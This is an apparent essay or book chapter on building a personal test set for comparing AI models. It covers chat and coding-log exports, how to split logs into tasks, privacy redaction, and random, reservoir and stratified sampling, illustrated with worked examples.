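People also select when they decide which of their conversations with a model to tell others about. Marc Zao-Sanders ranks the uses of generative AI each year, based on online posts and articles, and in 2025 he put therapy and companionship first. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a random sample of messages logged in the same period. Only 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4% were games and role play. Chatterji and colleagues concluded that the ranking was probably unrepresentative of use.

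The disagreement between "first" and "1.9%" is smaller than it looks. In *Making Sense of Research on How People Use AI*, Zao-Sanders (2025) replied that therapy and companionship made up only about 4% of his data. That was enough for first place because he had divided the data among more than 100 uses, whereas OpenAI's three largest categories covered nearly 80% of conversations. His ranking was also not a pure count, since he rated the uses by perceived usefulness and scale of impact, according to *How People Are Really Using Gen AI in 2025* (2025), Prevención Integral's reprint of his article.

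The categories don't match either. A request for help coping with a difficult week might count as therapy in a post and as practical guidance in a message log. The posts also cover every product, while the log covers only ChatGPT. The remaining difference is roughly two to one, and coding shows a similar difference, at 8% of the posts and 4.2% of the messages. Both differences are in the direction one would expect if people post about what matters to them, but they are weak evidence for it because the categories are so different.

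The gap for therapy may have grown since. Harvard Business Review's *How People Are Really Using AI in 2026* (2026) reports on the next edition, which covers 12,637 uses and again ranks therapy and companionship first. Neodata's *How People Are Really Using AI in 2026* (2026), a software vendor's summary of that edition, puts the category at 11% of the data, up from 5%, though Zao-Sanders's own starting figure was 4%. The new edition also added LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube as sources, which could explain some of the rise.

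Zao-Sanders argues that posts capture how strongly people feel and bring out uses that are rare but very important to someone. He doesn't present them as a measure of frequency. A user could likewise read her own posts and messages to friends as a reminder of which tasks had high stakes, but they would be a poor guide to how many such tasks she had.

Conversations that people share in full are also a selection. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had made public through a link. These conversations averaged 4.62 turns, compared with 1.61 in WildChat, a collection recorded automatically with users' consent. An automatic filter flagged 2.9% of the users' messages as toxic, compared with about 6% in WildChat. Yan and colleagues suggest that people share the conversations they consider appropriate or valuable, though the two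 collections also cover different products.

If the example user built her test set from conversations she had shared or bookmarked, she would probably be selecting tasks that the model had done well. In the extreme case, where she kept only tasks that A did well, A would score 100% and B would score 87.7%, a gap of 12.3 points. The true difference in their frequency scores is 1.3 points.

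## Turning usage history into a list of tasks

To draw a random sample, the user first needs a list of tasks to draw from, called a sampling frame. The list shouldn't depend on her memory or on how well a model did. Chatbots and coding tools keep records of most of what she asked. She has to collect those records, decide where each task begins and ends, and give each task one row in a spreadsheet, with columns for the date, the product, the type of task, a short description and the location of the original.

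### Exports from chatbots

Users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can download their past conversations. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, a ChatGPT export can take up to seven days to arrive. The export is a ZIP file containing a viewer that opens in a browser and the conversations in JSON, a structured text format that a short program can turn into a spreadsheet. Larger exports may split the conversations into several numbered files, according to OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts*, so a program that reads only one file could miss months of use.

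Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected such exports from 300 people and describe their contents in *Bowling with ChatGPT*. The conversation data include what the user and ChatGPT wrote, the time, the model used, and ID numbers for the message and its conversation. Other files list the replies the user rated and the conversations she shared. The user therefore gets her tasks in chronological order, along with any thumbs-down ratings, which she could use to divide up the log.

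Anthropic's *Export your Claude data* describes a similar download, which she can request on the web or in the desktop app but not on a phone. For Gemini she has to use Takeout, Google's general export service, which can also repeat the export on a schedule. Google's *Download your Gemini Apps data* explains that the chats are under "My Activity", and that the box marked "Gemini" covers only Gems, which are customised versions of the chatbot.

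Merging the exports is harder than getting them. Krausality's *I Tried Exporting My Gemini Chats* (2025) found that Gemini's export was one flat list of questions and answers, with no conversation IDs or titles. If Google hasn't changed the format since, the user has to work out which exchanges belonged together. Krausality considers timestamps useless for reliably rebuilding whole chats, but the user only has to decide whether neighbouring exchanges concerned the same piece of work, and she can draw on her memory of it.

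She should convert all times to one time zone and sort the combined list by time. If she asked two chatbots the same question within a few minutes, the two records will then be close together, and she can enter them as one task.

### Logs from coding tools

Coding agents usually keep their records on the user's own computer. Anthropic's Claude Code writes a plain-text transcript of each session, and Anthropic notes that it contains anything that passes through a tool, including file contents and command output. *Session Management in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) shows that OpenAI's Codex CLI saves one file per session in folders arranged by date. GitHub's Copilot CLI also stores sessions locally, but by default it copies them to the user's GitHub account. According to GitHub, the user can search them there together with sessions from the VS Code editor.

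Claude Code deletes its transcripts after 30 days by default, so a frame that should cover 90 days can miss the first 60. Suppose the example user makes all her code changes in Claude Code, spreads them evenly over the 90 days and starts collecting on the last day. Only 50 of her 150 code changes are left, so they make up 5.6% of her frame instead of 15%. Even if she tested every task in the frame, she would get 90.6% for model A and 87.9% for model B, which makes A's lead about twice as large as it should be.

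She can avoid this by raising the setting `cleanupPeriodDays` before the period begins. Willison (2025) set it to 99,999 days and had 379 megabytes of logs at the time. Recent versions don't apply the 30-day rule to sessions that she started or last continued in the Claude desktop app, unless her settings specify otherwise.

### What the record leaves out

The simplest gaps in a usage history are chats the user has deleted. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* states that neither she nor its support staff can restore deleted chats, though chats she has archived remain in her account. Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months by default, and a user who has shortened this to three months has barely enough history to cover a 90-day period.

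Some chats never enter the history. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* describes a mode in which a conversation disappears from the user's view when she leaves it, unless she saves it first. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* describes the equivalent for Claude. In Gemini, the same thing happens to every chat while the Keep Activity setting is off, but Google turns this setting on by default for adults.

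| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Download link lasts** | 24 hours (export from settings) | 24 hours, and may work only once | 7 days |
| **Files the user uploaded** | Included in the exports Karnam and colleagues describe | Not included | Included |
| **Chats missing from the history** | Temporary chats, unless saved | Incognito chats | Chats with Keep Activity off |
| **Work accounts** | No self-service export from Business, Enterprise or Healthcare | Only if an owner of the organisation allows it | Administrator controls what Google keeps |

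Spoken tasks can be preserved, but often as audio. Claude exports include voice recordings the user has shared with Anthropic, and Google stores both transcripts and audio of Gemini's live conversations while Keep Activity is on. A user has to transcribe a recording before she can list the tasks in it, so she may be tempted to skip it. She can also lose a large part of her history when she loses access to a work account. If she is about to merge her personal ChatGPT workspace into her employer's, she should export it first, because she may not be able to afterwards.

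These losses probably affect some types of task more than others. People have more reason to open a temporary chat for a question about a rash or a debt than for one about a film's release date. If the example user asked about 15 of her 50 decisions in temporary chats, leaving them out of the frame would raise A's frequency score only from 88.5% to 88.9%. But those 15 tasks account for 15% of the total stakes in her stream. She could save such chats from now on, or at least note the type of task and what depended on it.

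Researchers inside the companies also have incomplete data. Chatterji and colleagues left out deleted conversations, logged-out ChatGPT users, and anyone who had opted out of having their messages used for training.

### Diaries and prompts at random times

If no log exists, the user can make one by hand. She writes down each task when it happens, pastes in the prompt if she can, and briefly notes the stakes while she still knows them. This avoids errors of recall, but only for the tasks she remembers to enter.

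In a six-week study of smartphone use, presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in 2013, participants recorded at most 70% of their app uses, and in some conditions less than 40%. Recording also changed how they used their apps.

A diary entry takes nearly as much effort as a lookup, so lookups are the tasks most likely to go unrecorded. Suppose, using the study's figures only for illustration, that the example user records 40% of her lookups and 70% of everything else. Lookups would then make up 36% of the diary instead of 50%. Based on the diary, A would be at 86.5% and B at 86.4%, nearly erasing A's small lead.

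The change in behaviour is harder to deal with, because no later correction can recover questions she didn't ask. She might stop asking trivial questions to avoid recording them, but this isn't certain. Eisele, Vachon and colleagues note in *A Mixed-Method Investigation Into Measurement Reactivity to the Experience Sampling Method* that earlier studies disagreed about whether repeated questioning changes people's behaviour.

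Those studies concern *experience sampling*, in which an alarm goes off at random times and the participant reports what she is doing. Naab et al. point out that such reports rely less on reconstruction than later ones do, but that their quality depends on catching a representative sample of situations. This is difficult with a task stream because an alarm is 40 times as likely to interrupt a 40-minute code change as a one-minute lookup.

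The user can remove this bias by using the alarm to choose a stretch of time instead of a moment. She divides her 16 waking hours into one-hour blocks and has her phone pick two at random each day. The alarm goes off at the end of each chosen hour, and she lists every task she began during that hour. If it went off at the start, she might put off a question until the hour was over. Every task has the same one-in-eight chance of entering the list, however long it took. From a stream of 1,000 tasks she would get about 125, and she would never have to remember more than an hour back.

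### Conversations, messages and tasks

Once she has the records, she has to decide what to count, and her choice can change the result completely. Conversations and messages are easy units to use because software already marks them off.

Chatterji and colleagues' study of ChatGPT use shows some of the options. For the main sample, they drew about 1.1 million conversations with equal chances and took one message from each. In a draw like this, a message in a two-message conversation has 16 times the chance of a message in a 32-message conversation. (They also adjusted the weights to keep a fixed ratio to the total number of messages sent, because the table they drew from was itself a sample taken at varying rates. That corrects for changes over time and probably leaves the balance between long and short conversations alone.)

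A second sample had 1.58 million messages from about 130,000 users, with each user represented in proportion to how many messages they sent. A third took at most six messages from each of those users. The second design suits questions about ChatGPT's total traffic, and the third suits questions about its typical user. With only one user, those questions are the same, but she still has to choose whether to count conversations or messages.

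Suppose her log has 80 conversations of 2 messages and 20 conversations of 32 messages. The long ones are 20% of the conversations but contain 80% of the messages (640 of 800). Suppose also that each short conversation contains one lookup, each long one contains three code changes, and the models succeed as often as in the first example.

| Unit she counts (invented data) | Share from long conversations | Model A | Model B |
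|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 20% | 90.8% | 88.0% |
| Message | 80% | 75.2% | 82.0% |
| **Task** | 43% | **84.9%** | **85.7%** |

Model A leads by nearly three points if she counts conversations, but B leads by nearly seven if she counts messages and by less than one if she counts tasks.

Real conversations vary at least this much. In the exports that Karnam and colleagues collected, a conversation averaged 6.0 exchanges (a prompt and its reply), with a standard deviation of 17.8, so a few conversations must have been far longer than the rest. The average duration was 16.6 hours, which suggests that people sometimes came back to an old conversation days or weeks later. The users were all regular users with at least 100 conversations each, and occasional users may have shorter conversations.

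The best reason to count tasks rather than messages or conversations is that success and stakes are properties of the whole task. A user who asks for a letter wants one she can use, and her follow-up message "make it shorter" has no value to her apart from that letter. The number of conversations depends partly on habit. Someone who keeps one chat open for all her lookups has a single conversation where another person has 500.

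Messages have a worse problem, because the number in each task depends on how well the model did. Drawing them at random would therefore select on outcome again, even if she never looked at the outcomes. Suppose a writing task takes 2 messages when model A succeeds and 8 when it fails and she has to keep correcting it. A succeeds on 270 of her 300 writing tasks, which produce 540 messages, and the 30 failures produce 240. If she drew messages at random and took the task behind each one, A would appear to succeed on 69% of her writing tasks instead of 90%.

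The drawback of tasks is that someone has to decide where each one starts and ends, and two people could divide the same conversation differently. The user can check how much this matters by splitting the same 50 conversations twice, a week apart, and comparing the number of tasks of each type. She could also have a language model make the first pass. It would need to see the earlier messages, as Chatterji and colleagues' classifiers did, because "now do the same for March" can't be understood by itself.

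### Rules for splitting a log

A message usually starts a new task if she would have sent it even if the previous reply had been perfect. For example, she might ask for a cover letter after the model has finished her CV. Corrections, complaints and requests to finish an incomplete answer belong to the original task, because a perfect reply would have made them unnecessary.

Retries never count as new tasks, whether she pressed the button for another answer, edited her prompt or started again in a new chat. They can be hard to identify in the files. Portable AI Memory's *OpenAI / ChatGPT* describes ChatGPT's conversation file as a graph, so a conversation can split into branches. A program that treats each branch as a separate conversation would count a retried task twice. Similarly, Codex users can resume a coding session or fork it into a second one, so one task may be spread over two files.

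If the user accepts a follow-up that the model proposed, such as turning a list into a table, it should count as part of the original task unless she would have asked for it herself. Otherwise a model that makes more offers would add more tasks to her stream. In Karnam and colleagues' data, people followed a direction suggested by ChatGPT in 18.3% of exchanges, and the share of conversations where this happened at least once rose from about 11% to almost 50%.

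Each unrelated piece of work in a chat gets its own line, so three unrelated questions in a single message get three lines. If a task depends on an earlier one, she should note which parts of the earlier task it needs.

Automated calls can far outnumber her other tasks. When she asks a coding agent to fix a bug and it calls a model 60 times, that is one task, because she wanted one thing done. But a script that sorts 400 emails every night would add 36,000 calls over 90 days to a frame of 1,000 tasks, and her test set would consist almost entirely of emails. She can usually choose the script's model separately from the one she talks to, so the script should have its own frame and test.

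### Saving the context

A line in a spreadsheet is enough to draw a task but not to run it again. ezyang describes two ways to preserve a coding task. For a *codebase task*, the user records the Git commit (a saved snapshot of all the project's files) from when she made the request. To test a new model, she restores that snapshot and has the model do the whole job. If she wants to run the resulting code, she also needs the same software libraries, which she can reinstall using lockfiles that list their exact versions.

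A *transcript task* contains only the conversation up to the reply that matters. It takes less work to set up, and it suits checks she can make by reading the output, such as whether a model keeps adding code that hides errors. To build one, she needs to know exactly what text the tool sent to the model, and ezyang thinks this rules out most of the popular closed-source code editors.

The codebase form is better for choosing between models, because a transcript includes decisions made by the model she first used. Likewise, for a letter to a landlord, she should save the lease, the landlord's email and her request, not just the chat where she drafted it. She can do most of this after drawing her items, but she has to save uploaded files and uncommitted edits at the time of the request, because Claude exports don't include the files and Git can't restore the edits. She should also record the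 date of each lookup, since the right answer may have changed.

Some of the context is invisible to her. ChatGPT saves facts about its users as "memories" and can use them in later conversations. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 of these memories from 80 users and found that 96% were saved without an explicit request. They searched for phrases such as "remember" and "note that", so they may have missed requests worded differently, but the share is high enough that a user can't assume she knows what context ChatGPT had.

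If she replays an item with memory switched on, ChatGPT may have saved something from the original conversation, including her corrections. OpenAI's temporary chats have an unpersonalised setting that uses no memories or custom instructions. If she uses it, she should paste in whatever background the task needs and give every model the same text. Memory might still be a good reason to stay with a product she has used for years, but she should weigh it separately from the model's ability.

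### Why later turns are hard to replay

Most messages people send come after the first exchange in a conversation. In Karnam and colleagues' 138,231 conversations, about five in six of the 825,672 exchanges came later. A later message often makes sense only as a response to a particular reply. For example, "Use the second one, but warmer" makes no sense if the new model offered only one draft.

If the user keeps the old model's replies in the transcript and asks the new model to continue from there, she is testing how well it continues another model's work. ezyang expects transcripts to work best for comparing prompts, because earlier replies affect what comes next and a different model would have replied differently. This problem is especially bad for models that write out their reasoning before answering.

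Another option is to combine all her later messages into one complete request. Every model then gets the same text, but that text includes clarifications the first model lacked. In ezyang's terminal-recording example, explaining the timing in the prompt fixed the failure, so an item that included the explanation would no longer test what went wrong.

The most realistic method is to start again from the task's first message and talk to each model as she normally would. This takes longer, and by the third model she will know much better what she wants. She can limit the effect of this learning by deciding in advance which facts she will give in reply to clarifying questions and how many corrections she will allow, and by changing the order of the models from item to item. For a task that began halfway through a chat, she can supply the earlier material as a document, so that another model's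 replies don't appear in the chat as the current model's own.

### Privacy

A personal test set often contains other people's secrets as well as the user's. If the user pasted a colleague's email into one chatbot, the colleague hasn't agreed to have it sent to four more companies, and the user's employer may forbid it. Coding logs carry a more immediate risk. Anthropic warns that if Claude Code reads a file of passwords or a command prints one, the password ends up unencrypted in the transcript.

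Personal information is too common for her to leave out every item that contains it. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, found such information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages donated by ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. If she left out a third of her tasks for this reason, the omitted tasks would be very unlikely to be a random selection.

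Redaction only partly protects her. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which people stated things like their age, gender or religion, then had a language model guess the country, gender and age bracket of 1,057 users from the remaining messages. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The model got the gender wrong for half of the women and the age bracket wrong for everyone aged 45 or over, so a redacted history doesn't expose everybody equally. Most of the information about country and gender was already present in the first 5% of a history, which is the same share as 50 items from a stream of 1,000 tasks.

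Redaction can also change the task. If she deletes a child's weight from a question about a dose of medicine, the right response changes from a number to a request for the weight. A letter full of blanks may lead a model to comment on the blanks. Replacing details is usually better than deleting them. She can swap names, addresses and account numbers for invented ones, using the same substitute throughout, and keep any figure that affects the answer. She should always remove passwords and access keys.

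She can test whether her redactions matter by running both versions of a few items, several times each, on the provider that already has the originals. If the model succeeds about as often on the redacted versions, the changes are probably harmless, though a small effect wouldn't show up in so few items. If redaction would make an item unusable, she can write a substitute of the same type and difficulty, or compare only models that run on her own computer and those from the provider that has already seen the item.

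Temporary and incognito chats are a good place to run the items. OpenAI doesn't train on temporary chats unless the user saves them, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days. Anthropic doesn't train on incognito chats, though it keeps a copy for 30 days by default. Both kinds of chat also stay out of her history, so her next export won't list 50 test runs as new tasks.

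## Drawing items at random and by task type

Once the user has a list of her tasks, she can draw items from it at random. The examples below draw 40 items from the example user's 1,000 tasks.

### A simple random draw

She numbers the rows of her spreadsheet from 1 to 1,000 and fills a new column with random numbers. Many spreadsheets generate new random numbers whenever the sheet changes, so she pastes them in as fixed values. She then sorts the rows by the random numbers and takes the first 40 as her items. Every task has an inclusion probability of 4%, and every possible set of 40 tasks is equally likely.

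She should keep the shuffled list. If 40 items are too few, she can add rows 41 to 60, and the 60 together are still a simple random sample. But she shouldn't stop adding items as soon as the model she prefers is ahead, because the sample size would then depend on the results.

The draw may include two nearly identical tasks, such as two currency conversions. Both stay in the sample because she asked for both.

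### Taking every k-th task

A quicker method is to take tasks at a fixed interval. To get 40 items from 1,000 tasks, she needs every 25th, so she picks a random starting point between 1 and 25. If she gets 7, her items are tasks 7, 32, 57 and so on up to 982. Each task again has a 4% chance of being chosen.

If the list is in chronological order, this *systematic sampling* spreads the items evenly over the 90 days. A burst of 100 code changes in a row always supplies exactly four items, whereas a simple random draw could easily include one or seven.

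The method goes wrong when the interval matches a regular pattern in her use. Suppose she asks 75 tasks every week and saves her decisions for Sunday evening, so that the last four tasks of each week are decisions. Thirteen such weeks make 975 tasks, 52 of them decisions. Taking every 25th task selects the same three positions each week. If her starting point is between 22 and 25, she draws a decision every week, and 13 of her 39 items are decisions. From the other 21 starting points she draws none. The share of decisions is correct when averaged over all 25 starting points, but no single sample comes close to it.

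Real weeks are rarely so regular, and a few tasks more or less each week would break the pattern. Intervals based on the calendar are riskier because they stay aligned with her routine. If she took the first task of every day, she might get 90 questions about the weather. The simplest remedy is to shuffle the list. She could also choose an interval that doesn't fit evenly into a week's tasks, such as 23 instead of 25.

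### Sampling without a full log

Both methods need a finished list. A user who keeps no full log can draw her sample as she goes, using *reservoir sampling*. To end up with $n$ items, she saves her first $n$ tasks. For each later task, number $t$ in the stream, she draws a random whole number from 1 to $t$. If the number is $n$ or less, the new task replaces the saved item with that number. Otherwise she doesn't save it. Task $t$ is therefore saved with probability $n/t$.

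Here are the first three draws for someone who wants two items.

| New task | Random number | Result | Items saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Tasks 1 and 2) | | She saves both | Film date, cover letter |
| Task 3, a code fix | 1, out of 1 to 3 | Replaces item 1 | Code fix, cover letter |
| Task 4, a recipe | 3, out of 1 to 4 | Not saved | Code fix, cover letter |
| Task 5, a tenancy question | 2, out of 1 to 5 | Replaces item 2 | Code fix, tenancy question |

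All five tasks had the same chance of being there at the end. The film date had a 2/3 chance of surviving task 3, then 3/4 for task 4 and 4/5 for task 5, which multiply to 2/5. The tenancy question had a 2/5 chance of getting in, with nothing after it to push it out. In general, a task that arrives at position $t > n$ is in the sample after $N$ tasks with probability

$$\frac{n}{t} \times \frac{t}{t+1} \times \frac{t+1}{t+2} \times \dots \times \frac{N-1}{N} = \frac{n}{N}.$$

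She can therefore stop whenever she likes and still have a simple random sample of everything up to that point.

*Random Sampling with a Reservoir* (Vitter, 1985) compares this basic method with faster ones that skip over several records at a time. Black's dictionary entry on the algorithm notes that the computer scientist Donald Knuth credited it to Alan Waterman. The faster versions matter for huge files, but one person's tasks arrive slowly enough for the basic method to keep up.

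For a sample of 40 from 1,000 tasks, she would save about 168 tasks over the 90 days and replace 128 of them with later ones. This is far less work than saving the files and context for all 1,000, and she does it while the files are still at hand. She should draw the random number before she reads the model's answer, so that she isn't tempted to keep a task because the answer was bad.

The weak point of this method is that she has to draw a number for every task, including ten-second lookups, and any task she forgets to count has no chance of entering the sample. She should also tally how many tasks of each type she gives the model, so she can later correct the sample's mix of task types.

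### Why a drawn task has to stay

The draw will eventually include a task that is tedious to set up, such as a code change that depends on an old version of a large project. The next code change on the list might take a tenth of the time. Using that one instead seems harmless because the sample still has the same number of code changes.

Suppose 50 of the example user's 150 code changes are awkward in this way. Model A succeeds on 40% of them and model B on 70%, while both succeed on 85% of the other 100. These invented rates average out to the 70% and 80% in the first example. If she replaces every awkward change, both models score 85% on code changes, and the test set no longer shows that B is better at this type of task. A's frequency score is then 90.8% and B's is 87.9%, which roughly doubles A's lead.

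Tasks that are hard to set up are often hard for models too, so replacing them tends to make the scores too high.

Redrawing the whole sample because the first one looks odd has a similar effect, since each item's chance of being included then depends on what looks odd to her. To be sure of getting some decisions, she should draw them separately from the start.

### Items that can't be rerun or graded

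Some drawn tasks are unusable. The file may be gone, the question may have been about a live price, or she may no longer know enough to tell a good answer from a bad one. She should decide what counts as unusable before she runs any model, and if she removes an item for one model, she must remove it for all of them. If a model refuses a task or can't open a file that other models can, that counts as a failure and stays in the results.

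She then counts the unusable items by type and reports them with the score. Suppose she loses 6 of her 40 items: 1 lookup, 2 writing tasks, 2 code changes and 1 decision. Model A passes 30 of the other 34, or 88%. Its score on the full sample would have been 75% if it had failed all six missing items and 90% if it had passed them all. The true figure is probably closer to 88% than to 75%, but she can't confirm that from the 34 items. The breakdown by type matters because losing two of six code changes leaves a bigger gap than losing one of twenty lookups.

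She can bring the number back up to 40 by taking the next tasks of the same types from the shuffled list. This restores the mix of types and some of the precision. But the substitutes are all tasks she can grade, so the score still applies only to the gradable part of her stream, and she should still report the six lost tasks.

### Defining task types

Chance will often give her a lopsided sample. If she draws 40 items from the whole list, she will get no decisions about 12% of the time and four or more about 13% of the time, when a proportional sample would have two. To prevent this, she can divide the list into types, called *strata*, and draw from each separately.

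The example user can define the types by what she does with the output. She reads a lookup and moves on, sends a piece of writing to someone, runs a code change, and acts on advice about a decision. Tasks within a type then tend to have similar stakes, and she can grade them in similar ways.

She could also borrow a published scheme. Chatterji and colleagues sorted ChatGPT use into 24 topics and, separately, into asking, doing and expressing. Anthropic's Economic Index divides tasks into work, coursework and personal use. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) applied all three schemes to 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They also used software to group the conversations by content without fixed categories, which revealed uses that were not visible in the 24 topics. "Seeking Information" ranged from interpreting symptoms to celebrity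 trivia. In the example user's stream, that topic would combine her lookups with some of her decisions, which have much higher stakes. A published scheme would help her compare herself with other people, but it may not separate the tasks that she most needs to keep apart.

A language model can do the labelling. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella gave GPT-5-mini the published definitions of the 24 topics and the first five exchanges of each conversation, and checked each of their classifiers against human labels. A user can write a sentence or two defining each of her own types, have a model label the log, and then label 50 random tasks herself to see where she and the model disagree.

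She should have only a few types, and four or five is plenty for a sample of 40. Using the 24 topics instead would leave fewer than two items per topic. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, suggest five to ten strata for evaluations with much larger samples, and fewer when there are few items to grade. In one of their tests, a sample of 100 spread over 40 strata left 30 of them with only two items each, and halving the number of strata gave better estimates. If a type is so rare that it would get less than one item, she can merge it with the type with the most similar stakes.

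Mislabelling does limited damage. Suppose the model labels 20 of her 50 decisions as lookups because they are phrased as short factual questions ("can I take these two pills together?"). The lookup stratum now has 520 tasks, on which A succeeds 94.6% of the time instead of 96%, and the decision stratum has 30. Weighted by those sizes, A's frequency score is still 88.5%. Dividing the list helps her less, though, because the strata are slightly more mixed.

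The score becomes biased if she corrects the label of a drawn item but keeps the old counts. If she takes the mislabelled decisions in her sample out of the lookup group but still gives that group a weight of 520, she gets 89.2%. For the overall score, each item has to keep the weight of the group she drew it from. She can still use the corrected labels to see how each model did on decisions. Mislabelling matters much more once she weights by stakes, because those 20 decisions would then count as lookups.

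### Allocating items in proportion to use

The simplest way to divide the items is in proportion to the size of each type. If $N_h$ of the $N$ tasks are of type $h$, that type gets

$$n_h = n \, \frac{N_h}{N}$$

of the $n$ items. For the example user this gives 20 lookups, 12 writing tasks, 6 code changes and 2 decisions. She sorts each type by the column of random numbers and takes that many from the top. Alternatively, she can sort the whole list by type and take every 25th task, which gives her the same four numbers automatically.

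Each item represents 25 tasks, so the plain average of the 40 results estimates the frequency score. When the number of items per type isn't whole, she rounds it and weights each type's average by $N_h/N$, that type's share of all tasks.

Software testers have long divided their tests in proportion to use. John Musa, who managed software projects at Bell Labs, used the term *operational profile* for a complete list of a system's operations and their probabilities. He presented an overview, *The operational profile in software reliability engineering*, at a conference in 1992. His standard example is a call-forwarding service based on a real AT&T project. In *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model* (Musa, 1999), fax calls make up 15% of the service's use, so they get 15% of the test cases. His undated StickyMinds article, *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*,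 gives them 17%, or 85 of 500 cases.

Musa's main aim was to find faults and fix them. In *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, Musa and Williams (2014) illustrate the benefit of dividing repair time in proportion to use. In their example, one operation accounts for 90% of use and another for 10%. Each has ten faults, and a team has ten hours to fix them at one an hour. Splitting the time equally leaves five faults in each operation, or 5 when weighted by use ($0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 5$). Spending nine hours on the first operation and one on the second leaves a weighted total of 1.8 ($0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 9$).

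But in this example the team would do even better to spend all ten hours on the common operation, which leaves $0.1 \times 10$, or 1. So proportional allocation isn't the best way to remove faults here, though it does give the rarer operation some time. The case for it is stronger for estimating an average, as with a personal test set, because the sample then has the same mix as the stream.

In the same profile, recovery from a hardware failure has a probability of one in a million, so dividing 500 test cases in proportion to probability would give it 0.0005 of a test. Musa and Williams recommend running every operation at least once unless it is both very rare and non-critical. A user can adopt the same rule for her task types, as long as she then weights the extra items down to match how rarely they occur. How many more decisions she should draw because of their stakes is a question for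 the weighting.

The user can skip Musa's step of making up test cases, because she draws real tasks. Once Musa's tester knows how many fax calls to test, he has to make them up, and in the StickyMinds article, he chooses among different kinds of fax call with equal probability, however common each kind is. In the user's sample, the common kinds of lookup turn up more often because they are more common among her real tasks.

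### What stratifying does for precision

Drawing by type guarantees her two decisions, but it makes the frequency score only slightly more precise. Write $W_h$ for the share of type $h$ in the stream and $p_h$ for a model's success rate on it. The standard error of the stratified estimate is

$$\sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2 \, \frac{p_h (1 - p_h)}{n_h}}.$$

(This leaves out a small correction for drawing from a finite list, which would lower all the standard errors here by about 2%.)

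With proportional allocation, the sum simplifies to $\frac{1}{n}\sum_h W_h \, p_h(1-p_h)$. For model A, the four types contribute 0.0192, 0.0270, 0.0315 and 0.0120, which add up to 0.0897. Dividing by 40 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 4.7 percentage points. A simple random draw of 40 has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.885 \times 0.115/40}$, or 5.0 points, and would need about five more items to match the stratified draw.

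Stratifying by task type lowers model B's standard error only from 5.3 points to 5.2. It removes the chance error from drawing too many or too few tasks of each type, which is large only if success rates differ a lot between types. B's rates run from 75% to 90%, so the mix hardly affects its score. Most of the error comes from whether B happens to pass or fail the particular lookups and letters she draws, and stratifying doesn't remove that.

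When she calculates the standard error from her own results, she has to use the success rates in the sample, and two decisions are too few to estimate a rate reliably. If a model passes both, its estimated success rate on decisions is 100%, so decisions add nothing to the standard error. Liu and colleagues found the same weakness with larger samples. For one system they tested with 100 items in ten strata, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 86% of the time.

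### How much others have gained

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, measured the gain from stratifying on six datasets. For each dataset, they used a small sample to estimate the error rate of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as images or loan records into categories. They repeated each kind of draw hundreds of times and compared the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the estimate and the true error rate. In the table, 1 means that the stratified draw had the same mean squared error as a simple random one, and 2 means that it had half as much. Numbers after the ± are standard errors.

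| Data | Items drawn | Strata | Gain from stratifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | Predicted digit | 0.95 ± 0.07 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 200 | Brightness | 1.01 ± 0.11 |
| Breast cancer | 40 | A cell measurement and the classifier's score | 1.22 ± 0.08 |
| Credit default | 2,000 | One attribute of the client | 0.86 ± 0.11 |
| A company's own data | 500 | Predicted class and model version | 2.57 ± 0.17 |

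On the same scale, the example user's gain is 1.13 for model A and 1.02 for model B.

The two figures below 1 show that a sensible-looking grouping can be useless. The digit classifier got 99% of the images right, so there were few errors to separate, and grouping by predicted digit apparently didn't separate them. The figures don't show that stratifying did harm, since both are within one and a half standard errors of 1 and, in theory, a proportional draw is almost never less precise than a simple random one.

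Marsigli and Lopez de Haro's own method also draws more of the cases within each stratum that the classifier is likely to have got wrong, then weights the results to compensate. On the digits, this made the squared error about nine times smaller than with a simple random draw of 100. The method needs a score for every case that indicates how likely an error is, which a classifier produces as a by-product but a chat history doesn't contain. Even if the user had such scores for model A, they would indicate A's likely failures, so the sample would be less efficient for judging B. The earlier sample with 25 of A's failures and 25 of its successes had the same drawback.

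Liu and colleagues studied a situation closer to hers, in which people grade the answers of language models. They took datasets where people had already graded every answer, revealed only the grades of the answers that a sampling method selected, and compared the resulting estimate with the result from all the grades. A language model or a similar program had scored each answer, and answers with similar scores went into the same stratum.

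Stratifying helped in every setup where the researchers reported the comparison. Without it, the squared error was between 1.07 and 1.62 times as large on three datasets of human preferences, and up to 2.96 times as large on a fourth dataset, where people judged whether cited evidence supported an answer. The gain disappeared when they shuffled the scores among the answers, so it came from the information in the scores and not from dividing up the list alone.

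Grouping tasks by type probably won't produce gains this large, because a label such as "writing task" describes only the question, while a judge's score rates a particular answer. To get the same benefit, a user would have to run each model she wanted to compare on all 1,000 tasks and have a judge score every answer. She would also have to save the context for every task, which random sampling was meant to avoid.

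### Correcting the mix after the draw

Even after drawing a simple random sample, she can correct for its mix of task types if she knows how many tasks of each type the stream contains. She averages the results within each type, then weights each average by that type's share of the stream.

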